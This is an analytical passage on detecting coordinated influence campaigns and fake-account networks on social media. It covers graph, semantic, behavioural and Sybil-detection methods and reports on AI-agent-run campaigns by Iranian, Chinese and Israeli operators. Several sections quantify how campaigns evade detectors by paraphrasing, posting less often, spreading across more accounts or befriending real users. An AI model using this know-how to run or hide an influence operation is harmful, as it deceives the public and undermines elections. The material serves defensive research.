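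A network may also stay in use after the campaign that exposed it. In *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*, Voltsichina and van der Noordaa describe how investigators mapped reposts of popular posts about the 2025 Dutch elections and identified more than 550 fake accounts. According to Alliance4Europe's *Hungarian elections report CIB Network* (2026), the same accounts later used the same methods to boost posts favourable to Russia and to Viktor Orbán before the Hungarian elections. This is good evidence that someone kept control of the accounts between the two elections, but it does not show whether that was a government with an interest in both countries or a company selling its services to different clients.

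Some accounts in a group may have no operator at all. Real people the campaign has won over may repost the same messages as quickly and as often as the fake accounts do. Minici and colleagues report that only 37% of the ties in their Cuban graph joined two accounts of the same kind. The rest joined a campaign account to an ordinary one, so any large group in that graph would probably contain many ordinary users.

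Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* sets a stricter standard for pro-Chinese and pro-Russian accounts on X. It counts an account as malign only if the account posts automatically or appears to misrepresent who runs it, so openly promoting either country's views is not enough. Applying this standard means examining each account in a group individually, since a sincere supporter and a paid one may have the same ties.

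## What fluent generated text hides and what it leaves

Several of the co-action ties described so far appear only when two accounts post the same words. An operator can use a language model to send out one message in hundreds of versions. Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* describes at least 400 X accounts that did this to promote figures and policies of the second Trump administration.

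To measure what investigators can still find, researchers need campaigns whose members they know for certain. Telegram, a messaging service on which public channels broadcast to subscribers, moderates little and publishes no lists of campaign accounts, so no ready-made test set existed. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore created their own campaigns and planted them in real Telegram data.

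### Planting campaigns among real channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025. The messages are mostly in English and Russian, and about a fifth concern the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. The nodes in this test are channels, not personal accounts.

Each planted campaign consists of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which exist only in the researchers' files. Each channel imitates the style of a real one and publishes ten ordinary posts a day about real headlines, mixed with narrative posts that push the campaign's story. All the stories are fictional. Some contain a distinctive name, such as that of an invented relief group said to divert aid convoys, and others are vague rumours, such as that a new humanitarian corridor will open.

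The 20 campaign designs combine different choices:

- The channels copy one text, paraphrase it, paraphrase it in a mixture of English and Russian, or restate it in their own borrowed voices (the "persona" style).
- They post within five minutes of each other or spread their posts over six hours.
- They include a shared link or leave it out.
- They are active in a calm fortnight in July 2025 or in the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war in June, when the real channels were busiest.
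- They publish four narrative posts a day or only one.

The researchers generated each campaign three times and ran five detectors on it. The first four detect identical text within an hour, the same link within an hour, posts in the same two-minute slots, and heavy word overlap within six hours. The fifth measures semantic similarity by turning each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finding close matches within six hours. Because English and Russian posts share one numerical scale, it can match a post with its translation.

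Antonakaki and Ioannidis correct the ties based on matching posts for how much each channel publishes. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

### What each detector found

The table covers nine of the designs, each with ten campaign channels. The first five columns of results give the ROC-AUC for separating campaign channels from real ones. The last column gives the share of the semantic detector's ten top-ranked channels that belonged to the campaign.

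| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Word overlap | Semantic | Semantic, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Copied, over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
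| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Persona, over six hours, wartime | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 87% |
| Paraphrased vague rumour, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Persona, vague rumour, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Identical-text detection was perfect on copied posts and no better than chance on everything else. Synchrony scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted together, but 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread out. The link detector worked only when there was a link to detect. An investigator who relies on any one of these signals will therefore miss a campaign that changes the habit the signal depends on, and making that change with a language model takes almost no effort.

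Word overlap remained useful for longer because a paraphrase usually keeps the names in a story. But it scored only 0.63 on a campaign of five channels, because each channel had fewer partners to match.

Semantic similarity reached 1.00 on all 18 designs with four narrative posts a day, including the translated ones. Paraphrasing and translation therefore did very little to hide the campaign, but posting less often hid it much better. At one narrative post a day, the ROC-AUC was still 0.94 for the paraphrased rumour and 0.87 for the persona version, but the ten highest-ranked channels included, on average, at most one from the campaign.

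### Why a good ranking can have a bad top ten

A ROC-AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 of the 195 real channels, or 6%, rank above the average campaign channel. If those 12 came first and the ten campaign channels took places 13 to 22, the ROC-AUC would be 0.94, but the top ten would contain no campaign channels. Average precision would be 0.29, close to the 0.32 that the detector scored. At a ROC-AUC of 0.87, about 25 real channels rank above the average campaign channel.

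This is manageable with so few channels, since an investigator who read the first 22 in the example would find the whole campaign. But on the invented platform with 100,000 accounts, the same 6% would put about 6,000 innocent accounts ahead of a typical campaign account.

The scoring formula helps to explain why the quiet campaigns ranked low. If each narrative post matches one post on every partner channel and no ordinary posts match, two channels that each publish four narrative posts and ten ordinary ones a day have a tie of 4/14, or 0.29. Five such ties add up to a score of 1.43. With one narrative post a day, the tie is 1/11 and the score is 0.45. In one week of July, the median score for a large group of the real channels was 0.14, and nine in ten scored below about 0.44. The loud campaign's score is far above that range, but about a tenth of the real channels score as high as the quiet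 one. Collecting data for longer would not raise the quiet campaign's score, because the ratio of narrative to ordinary posts would stay the same.

### Innocent channels on the list

Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels, then counted the real channels it also flagged. For campaigns with four narrative posts a day, the semantic detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels, or less than one channel. For the quiet persona campaign, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 channels, so only about one in five flagged channels belonged to the campaign.

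The rate of these errors varied by political perspective. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels the researchers had labelled "alternative geopolitics", 29% of those that collect open-source military reports and 27% of those aligned with Iran. The figures were 16% for pro-Russian channels, 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones, and zero for Israeli ones. Most of the flagged channels repeat the same news agencies or official outlets, so their posts are similar even without a hidden operator.

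The pattern can change with the detector and the campaign. When the researchers tested word overlap during the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), though the percentages for the smaller groups are rough. An investigator who used one of these detectors to look for quiet campaigns could still end up investigating one political side much more than another, and could not assume that the bias would stay the same in the next crisis.

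The test also treats every real channel as independent, although nobody knows whether some of them secretly work together. The collection includes Russian and Iranian state outlets, so a detector that flags two of them might have found real coordination that the researchers did not plant.

### When the other channels are also machine-written

In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the human background with a simulated one. They had Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, write posts as 100 of the real channels. For each channel, the model received a description, eight old posts as style examples, and a feed of recent messages. The real posts of 20 state-affiliated channels supplied the news. They then added campaign channels that the same model had written.

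Every detector failed. Semantic similarity had found the paraphrased campaign perfectly among real channels, but in this test it scored 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. In this and two similar tests, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 innocent channels to catch eight of the ten campaign channels.

The innocent channels were too much alike. Their median similarity score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of the real channels. Spread over five ties, that is more than one match per post between a typical channel and each of its closest partners. The same model kept reacting to the same headlines, so the whole simulated network looked like a campaign.

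Real platforms could move in this direction if ordinary users also write with models, as many already do. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts, and research showing that AI text is less diverse than human text. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. An older estimate for Reddit, cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), was only 2.5% of posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

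The share may also keep growing. Wu and colleagues analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts and found that the same author's posts drew more reactions and comments when they relied more on AI. Authors who increased their use of AI also began to post more often.

However, the simulation cannot show how far this will go. Its channels all shared one model and nearly the same instructions, whereas people use different models and supply their own opinions, jobs and grievances. The simulated channels also wrote about the conflict unrealistically often. In the three-month run, 52% of their messages concerned it, compared with 27% of the real channels' messages. People may also use AI less for the subjects that campaigns focus on. On LinkedIn, the fifth of authors who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least.

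The campaign channels in the experiment also published an average of 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. By the arithmetic above, four narrative posts among that many would give a score of only about 0.40, slightly less than the quiet campaign's 0.45. Some of the failure might therefore have occurred even among human-written posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that the experiment mixes the two causes, though they consider the similar background much the larger one. Finding out what is happening on a real platform requires measuring every year how similar its ordinary accounts are.

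The simulation also showed that a detector can flag innocent channels that a campaign has influenced. When some innocent channels could see the campaign's posts, they began to repeat its story in their own words. In each of the two runs of the paraphrased campaign, 15 channels did so, with 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other, and the semantic detector flagged 11 of the 15. When no innocent channel could see the campaign, none repeated its story. Real people are probably harder to influence than these simulated channels.

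### Looking for signs of a language model

The best-known attempt to find a real network by recognising machine-written text directly uncovered fox8, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency and used ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer (2023) explain in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* that they discovered it because the operator was careless. They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase that often appears when ChatGPT refuses a request, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to be people sharing something the chatbot had said. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites, and the researchers used those links to find the rest of the network.

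Yang and Menczer then tested whether software could have found the accounts from their writing. They averaged the scores that OpenAI's text detector gave to each account's tweets. The F1 score was 0.84 on equal numbers of fox8 and human accounts. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen".

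Text detectors have improved since then. Wu and colleagues used one that can distinguish human, AI-edited and AI-generated text with 90% accuracy, but they applied it only to posts of at least 50 words, and many social media posts are shorter. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports 95.2% accuracy at telling Reddit posts from posts on Moltbook, a similar forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, but warns that this is not a general detector of AI text on human platforms. Operators can make detection harder by training a model further on real posts, which brings its writing closer to a human's, as *When Detection Fails* (2025) found.

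Even a perfect text detector would identify only whether a post was AI-generated, not who runs the account. It would flag a LinkedIn author who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post, and it would miss an operator's staff who write their own posts. It could help in a case like fox8, where shared links had already exposed the network.

### What accounts do, in what order

Other methods analyze an account's actions rather than its wording. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu studied 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, using activity from 2015 to 2018. They reduced each account's history to a sequence of situations and choices. A user who has just received a hostile reply, for example, can wait, start a new thread, comment on a post, or answer someone by agreeing, disagreeing or staying neutral.

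A table of 72 probabilities describes each account, with one probability for each combination of 12 situations and six choices. If someone received ten hostile replies, answered six of them with disagreement, waited after three and started a new thread after one, the row for that situation contains 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and three zeros. The researchers filled in the tables by counting and by more elaborate methods. The best of these trains one model to imitate the account and another to tell the imitation from the original.

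A classifier that used the best tables reached a macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one that used the text of the posts. Simple counting reached 93.9%, so the elaborate methods added little. Counting had a much larger advantage over text after only three actions, scoring 91.4% against 74.2%. The Russian accounts tended to begin by starting several threads, while most newcomers to Reddit begin by replying to other people.

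These figures come from balanced tests that matched each Russian account with one ordinary user. In the version based on ten actions, the best method caught 89% of the Russian accounts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. On the invented platform, where four operators run 200 of the 100,000 accounts, a method with those rates would flag about 178 of the operators' accounts and 8,500 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

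The test also covers only one operator, from before the spread of generative AI. Half of the 99 accounts mostly started threads, and another 31 mostly commented on posts. Both groups rarely replied to individual users, perhaps because doing so takes time. A language model removes that time constraint. In the fox8 network, replies made up 36% of the accounts' activity, though Twitter and Reddit differ too much for a direct comparison. The classifier consistently missed three of the Russian accounts, all of which mainly replied to other users. Schneider and colleagues could not find signs of propaganda in these three accounts' posts, so Reddit may have misidentified them or linked them to the operation through private records.

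To make the task harder, the researchers replaced 10% of each account's actions with random ones, which lowered the score from counting by only one point. The score stayed above 80% when they replaced half. But random actions poorly imitate someone who deliberately behaves like an ordinary user. When the researchers simulated hijacked accounts by taking the first half of each history from an ordinary user, counting scored 86.1% and text 86.6%, so behaviour no longer had an advantage.

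The 99 accounts also fell into three behavioural types, so grouping accounts by behaviour would have split this one operator's accounts into three.

### How much an account changes

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measure how much an account's behaviour varies from one session to the next. They write each account's activity as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, and split the string into sessions at every long pause. They then calculate the distance between each session and the one before. A session with two posts and one repost, followed by one with one post and two reposts, gives a distance of 0.2 if the analyst counts only single actions. A session containing only replies would be at the maximum distance of 1 from either.

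A second string records the types of content in the posts, such as links, images or hashtags, but not their text. The distances from both strings go into two histograms with ten bars each, and a classifier compares these 20 numbers with those of labelled accounts.

The table shows the F1 scores for fox8 and the average for 32 other campaigns on Twitter, along with three simpler methods.

| Method | fox8 | 32 campaigns |
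|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Reposting the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Being active at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The changes were good evidence in both cases and did not depend on ChatGPT's wording. The fox8 accounts switched between actions much as people do, but the kinds of content they posted varied more from session to session.

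The two simpler methods that did better on fox8 probably had an unfair advantage. Yang and Menczer took the human accounts for comparison from older datasets, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT existed. Accounts that were all active in 2023 are easy to separate from people who tweeted in earlier years and could hardly have reposted the same tweets. Both methods did much worse on the 32 campaigns, where the ordinary accounts had discussed similar topics in the same periods.

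The result for behaviour change needs similar caution because Ariyarathne and colleagues tested each account after training the classifier on all the others, so the training data included the rest of the campaign. They also used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. They found that accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways and that campaigns differ from each other. This could help tell operators apart, but they did not test that.

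### When software sets the schedule

Much of the older evidence about timing comes from the work habits of human operators. The Russian accounts on Reddit were busiest between noon and 2 p.m. London time, and they often posted twice within a minute and then not again for days. Software can post at any hour. It can also wait a different number of minutes before each post, which was enough to defeat the synchrony detector on Telegram.

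Moltbook offers some evidence of what automatic schedules look like. Software wakes many of its agents at fixed intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li expected low values when agents posted on the software's schedule and high values when a person repeatedly intervened. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, only 15.3% had values below 0.5, and 54.8% had values above 1.

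A 44-hour outage on Moltbook gives this interpretation some support. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage had irregular timing, which fits the idea that their owners were paying attention.

But irregular timing can also come from software, so an investigator cannot use it to tell whether a person or a program is in control. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, counting both comments and posts, and classified the timing of 99 as irregular. About a quarter of the gaps between actions lasted less than a second, far too short for a person, and the agents then went quiet. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to programs that send out posts in batches.

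Software can leave traces of its own. On Moltbook, Li found four accounts that coordinated to within a second and produced 32% of all comments. Changes to shared instructions can also affect many accounts at once. After Moltbook revised the file its agents follow, daily posts fell by half. If an operator updates the program behind 50 personas, an investigator might see them all change their habits on the same day, even if they never post at the same time.

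That would be evidence of shared software, but not necessarily of a shared operator. Moltbook's agents belong to thousands of different people and still responded together to the same file. Accounts run by two unrelated operators could look equally synchronised if both rent the same posting tool. An operator who writes a separate schedule for each persona might run accounts that don't look synchronised at all.

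## What changes when accounts are cheap

Even when a criminal group manages to replace a member, investigators can look into the new member's relatives, former partners and perhaps a police file. An operator who loses a social media account can have another running within minutes, and the new account may have no history to investigate.

Influence campaigns already had large stocks of fake accounts by 2019. That year, Twitter (now X) suspended about 200,000 accounts that belonged to a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong protests, according to Zhang (2026) in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*. X disclosed another Chinese farm of about the same size in August 2026.

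Software can now open and run the accounts with little human help. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents on openly available Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted from them and coordinated the messages. The information came largely from unnamed US officials and security researchers, who considered the campaigns crude.

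Cheap accounts cause three problems for link prediction. New accounts have no history to score, replacing accounts destroys ties that a model has already learned, and spreading a campaign over more accounts leaves less evidence about each pair of accounts.

### Accounts with no history

An account with no ties has an empty set of contacts Γ, so its common-neighbours, Adamic-Adar, degree-product and Katz scores with every other account are zero. These scores therefore can't distinguish two new accounts run by the same operator from two run by strangers. ALETHEIA has the same limitation because it forecasts ties from earlier weeks of contact.

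A co-action graph needs activity but not contacts, and the accounts that researchers have traced to the bot farm X reported taking down had very little activity. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X did not say who ran the farm or what its accounts were doing, apart from the 200 that posted about American AI.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, each of which had posted only two or three times before X suspended it.

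The similarity test by Silva and colleagues would have excluded these accounts, because it requires at least ten relevant posts from each one. Linvill could find them because they used such an obscure hashtag, but he also needed an archive of posts that X no longer displays. Most outside researchers don't have one. OpenAI had seen the same hashtag in "Data Center Bandwagon", so it may have been describing the same accounts.

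An account that lasts for three posts is hard to place in a graph, but it has little chance to influence anyone. Linvill called the episode a "non-story". Accounts that an operator has held in reserve may be more useful. Zhang quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts registered before he restricted sign-ups. Such accounts look old but may have no more history than new ones.

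### Ties that disappear with the accounts

Suppose an investigator has identified all 50 accounts of one operator, who then replaces a random 20% of them every week. After four weeks, about 20 of the original accounts remain. A known pair survives only if both of its accounts do, so about 205 of the 1,225 original pairs are left, or 17%. A model that had learned the original ties would have to learn most of the operator's current ties anew.

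An operator's methods may outlast its accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the Russian Doppelgänger campaign suddenly stopped in late January 2026, then returned in March with the same tactics but a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta recognised the activity and removed the accounts before the vote. However, the organisations behind Doppelgänger also started several smaller campaigns with different tactics, so a record of an operator's habits can go out of date.

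### The same work from more accounts

An operator with plenty of accounts can have each one post less. Suppose a campaign makes 1,000 posts, each containing one of 100 links, and no account posts the same link twice. If each account makes s posts and picks its links at random, two accounts will have s²/100 links in common on average.

| Accounts | Posts per account | Pairs | Links shared by an average pair | Total over all pairs |
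|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,225 | 4 | 4,900 |
| 100 | 10 | 4,950 | 1 | 4,950 |
| 500 | 2 | 124,750 | 0.04 | 4,990 |

With ten times as many accounts, the average pair shares only a hundredth as many links. The strict test described earlier required nine shared links. About five of the 1,225 pairs in the 50-account version would pass it, but no pair in the 500-account version could, because two accounts there can share at most two links.

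The total overlap hardly changes, but it is spread across so many pairs that a method has to combine the evidence from the whole group. Lowering the threshold to one shared link works poorly because, if ordinary accounts each pick 20 of 1,000 links at random, about a third of unrelated pairs will have at least one in common.

### How dense a group must be to stand out

Spectral methods combine evidence over a whole group. The analyst writes the account graph as a table with a row and a column for every account, enters 1 where two accounts have a tie and 0 elsewhere, and subtracts the average. The analyst then finds an eigenvector of the table, a list of scores, one per account, in which each score is proportional to a weighted sum of the scores, with the entries in that account's row as the weights. Accounts in a dense group raise each other's scores and end up at the top. The eigenvalue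 measures how strongly the scores reinforce each other.

Random ties produce such patterns as well. If n accounts have ties at random with probability q, the eigenvalues of this noise reach about 2√(nq). Now suppose k of the accounts form a group whose members have ties to each other with a higher probability, p. The group's strength is

s = k(p − q)

and its eigenvalue is about s + nq/s. This rises above the noise only if

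k(p − q) > √(nq)

On a platform with 100,000 accounts and an average of ten background ties each, q is 0.0001 and the limit is √10, or about 3.2. If an operator's 50 accounts each have ties to 20% of their group, the strength is 50 × 0.1999, or about 10. The group's eigenvalue is then about 11, well above the noise at 6.3, so the group can be detected. If they have ties to only 4% of the group, the strength is about 2, which is below the limit, and the group can't be detected.

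An account has roughly kp ties inside its group and nq ties by chance. For the group to be detectable, each account needs more inside ties than the square root of its background ties. With ten background ties per account, the limit is about 3.2, so two inside ties are too few whether the operator has 50 accounts or 500. In a noisier graph with 100 background ties per account, the limit rises to 10.

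The formula comes from random matrix theory. Nadakuditi (2012), in *On Hard Limits of Eigen-Analysis Based Planted Clique Detection*, works out the case where every pair in the group has a tie. The formula assumes a very large graph, independent ties and a similar number of background ties for every account. It is also unreliable when the average number of background ties is below about ln n. Here ln n is 11.5, so 3.2 is only a rough guide even in this example.

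Real account graphs are less orderly. One account with 10,000 ties produces an eigenvalue of about √10,000 = 100, which would hide the group's eigenvalue of 11 unless the analyst first corrects for popularity. Ties in a co-action graph are also not independent. If 40 people share a news story within the time window, each is tied to all the others, and this innocent group has a strength of about 40, four times that of the operator's visible group.

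The formula applies only when an analyst has nothing but the ties and knows none of the hidden accounts in advance. Suppose an investigator already knows 25 of the 50 accounts in the hidden group, where each pair has a 4% chance of a tie. On average, about seven of the other 25 will have ties to at least two of the known accounts, compared with fewer than one of the roughly 100,000 unrelated accounts. The investigator can therefore find several more members with hardly any false positives, even though the spectral method could not detect the group. Similar wording or posting times could also expose accounts that have too few ties to be found this way.

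### Following trust from real accounts

Computer scientists have studied identities that are easy to create since before social media became widespread. They call an account a Sybil if it is one of many false identities that one party controls. Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a system can practically never rule out Sybils without a central authority to vouch for identities.

SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues introduced in 2006, relies instead on the difficulty of befriending real people. One person can open any number of accounts and connect them to each other, but real people have to agree before they become friends with those accounts. SybilGuard therefore assumes that few ties, called attack edges, connect the fake accounts (Sybils) to real ones.

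To vet a stranger, an account sends routes from friend to friend and checks whether they cross the stranger's routes. Each account has a fixed rule that pairs every incoming tie with one outgoing tie. Long routes from two real accounts will almost certainly meet. Routes from Sybils can reach real accounts only through an attack edge, and routes that cross the same attack edge in the same direction merge. This limits how many Sybils SybilGuard accepts per attack edge, although on a large platform the limit can still be in the hundreds or thousands.

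SybilRank gives every account a score instead. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. The platform gives some trust to accounts that it knows are real. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

T(v) at the next step = sum of T(u) / k(u) over all friends u of v

SybilRank stops after a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. It must stop early because trust would eventually spread to the Sybils too.

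For example, suppose a network has 1,000 real accounts and 50 Sybils with ten ties each. All the trust starts spread evenly over the real accounts, then flows for ten steps. The table assumes that trust mixes quickly within each group.

| Attack edges | Average per Sybil | Sybil's score compared with a real account's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 50 | 1 | 66% |
| 150 | 3 | 98% |

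The Sybils fall to the bottom of the ranking when only five attack edges connect them to real accounts. But if each Sybil has three real friends, they are almost impossible to distinguish from everyone else, even though seven of each Sybil's ten ties are still to other Sybils. Anyone who controls the ties in a graph can distort the scores computed from them.

SybilRank worked well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users. Around 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension. When Tuenti's staff followed up reports from users, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

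The evidence from Renren, a Chinese social network, was much less favourable. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied more than 100,000 Renren Sybils that their own detector found and another 560,000 that Renren caught. Only a small share had a tie to any other Sybil, and the rest had mixed in among ordinary users, although the researchers had expected tight groups of Sybils.

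The dates of the friendships suggest that most ties between Sybils were accidental. The operators' software sent friend requests to popular accounts, some of which happened to be Sybils. The Renren detector relied on how accounts made friends. Sybils sent requests much faster than normal users and had fewer of them accepted, but they still gained enough real friends to defeat a method like SybilGuard.

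Tuenti and Renren may have had different kinds of users. For years, people could join Tuenti only with an invitation from a member, which probably made them warier of strangers. In any case, SybilRank cannot tell operators apart, because two operators' Sybils would both rank at the bottom of its list.

### When a model can make friends

SybilGuard and SybilRank rely on operators being unable to mass-produce friendships between fake accounts and real people. Language models weaken that assumption because they can keep up friendly conversations with strangers for thousands of personas at once.

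*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early case in which a commercial operator ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator's software used Claude, Anthropic's model, to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, and to write comments in the appropriate language and political voice. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. The operator used them to promote moderate views and aimed for long-term relationships, and none of their posts went viral.

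Anthropic does not report how many of those real people replied, followed back or became friends. Those numbers matter because a persona can create 500 interaction ties on its own by commenting on 500 strangers' posts. SybilRank would ignore these ties, since it counts only friendships that both sides have accepted. If an investigator treated every reply as a sign of trust, the persona would look well connected.

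One of the Iranian campaigns did gain followers, nearly 80,000 of them. An abridged reprint of the New York Times article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes agent-run accounts that posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, posted memes critical of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments.

In August, Meta had removed what was probably the same network. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), it had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* reports that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. That is an average of at least 2,500 followers per Instagram account, whereas the accounts Linvill found on X had no engagement. A few dozen personas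 with an audience can matter more than thousands without one, although some of these followers may have been fake too.

IntelEye, an Israeli company, had many more accounts, with agents controlling thousands of them across four platforms. The agents discussed Israel's coming election, and some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu while others opposed him, much as the Internet Research Agency's Facebook pages had taken opposite sides in Houston. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that a co-founder called the operation a safety experiment and conceded that the company should have told the platforms. Meta had already detected and removed most of the accounts it linked to the operation.

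### Traces of mass production

Opening and managing thousands of accounts leaves evidence of its own. Meta describes two very large scam networks that it removed in 2026. An influence operation with as many accounts would face similar problems.

One network had more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan. They had posted little or nothing and had few connections, so there was almost no behaviour to score. But someone had used a script to open them in bursts, and their registration details differed from those of normal new users. The script had also given accounts unpronounceable Hindi names. A language model would easily avoid that mistake but would not remove the bursts, although an operator who can wait could open the accounts more slowly.

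The other network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, which posted AI-generated pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. A small number of devices controlled a very large share of these accounts and Pages, though only Meta could see that. The posts also contained coded strings that outsiders could have seen. Meta believes the operators used them to track their campaigns, and an operator needs such a system more as it runs more accounts.

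Operators may also buy their accounts. Meta thinks one group probably created the 575,000 accounts for others to use, though it can't rule out that the same group created and used them. Meta also removed a network run from France and Spain that promoted Russian interests in Africa, and some of the network's fake profiles appeared to come from account farms.

A shared supplier is useful evidence of a shared operator, but it can easily mislead. Suppose a farm creates 400 accounts in one burst and sells 100 to each of four operators. The accounts form 79,800 pairs, of which 19,800 share an operator. Even if a test perfectly identified pairs from the same farm, only about 25% of those pairs would share an operator. That is still far better than the one in a million on the invented platform. The investigator could use creation dates to narrow the search and later behaviour to separate the operators,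 as long as the graph records the two kinds of tie separately.

Some operators connect their accounts to gain reach. Meta found a commercial network in Israel with 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, which it believes worked for several clients. The operators called their method "Mother-Child". Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments on the main accounts' posts so that the platforms would show those posts to more people. Two "child" accounts that keep commenting on the same "mother" have a common neighbour, which is what the simplest link prediction scores measure.

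A smaller operation can keep its accounts better separated. An Iranian network aimed at African countries had only 23 Facebook accounts and 11 Instagram accounts, along with some Pages and a group. Its operators used separate, clean devices and hid their IP addresses to avoid links between the accounts. Doing the same for 200,000 accounts would be much more work.

Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form. Meta says it found them through their behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, and concludes that these methods still work. But the report covers only the networks Meta caught, so it cannot show how many it missed. Meta also expects the defenders' advantage to shrink as agents improve.

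### Agents that work together without a plan

Language-model agents may also coordinate more visibly than their operator intended. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. Half of the ordinary agents leaned towards the campaign's side and half leaned against it. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

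The researchers tested three arrangements. In the simplest, the agents knew the goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, they also had a list of teammates. In the third, they met after every five rounds to review their results and suggest tactics, and a separate agent turned the most common suggestions into a plan. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, for 50 rounds each time.

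| | Shared goal only | Know their teammates | Plan together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible ties inside the group that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of reshares, campaign agents | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of reshares, ordinary agents | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of posts, campaign agents | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
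| Similarity of posts, ordinary agents | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

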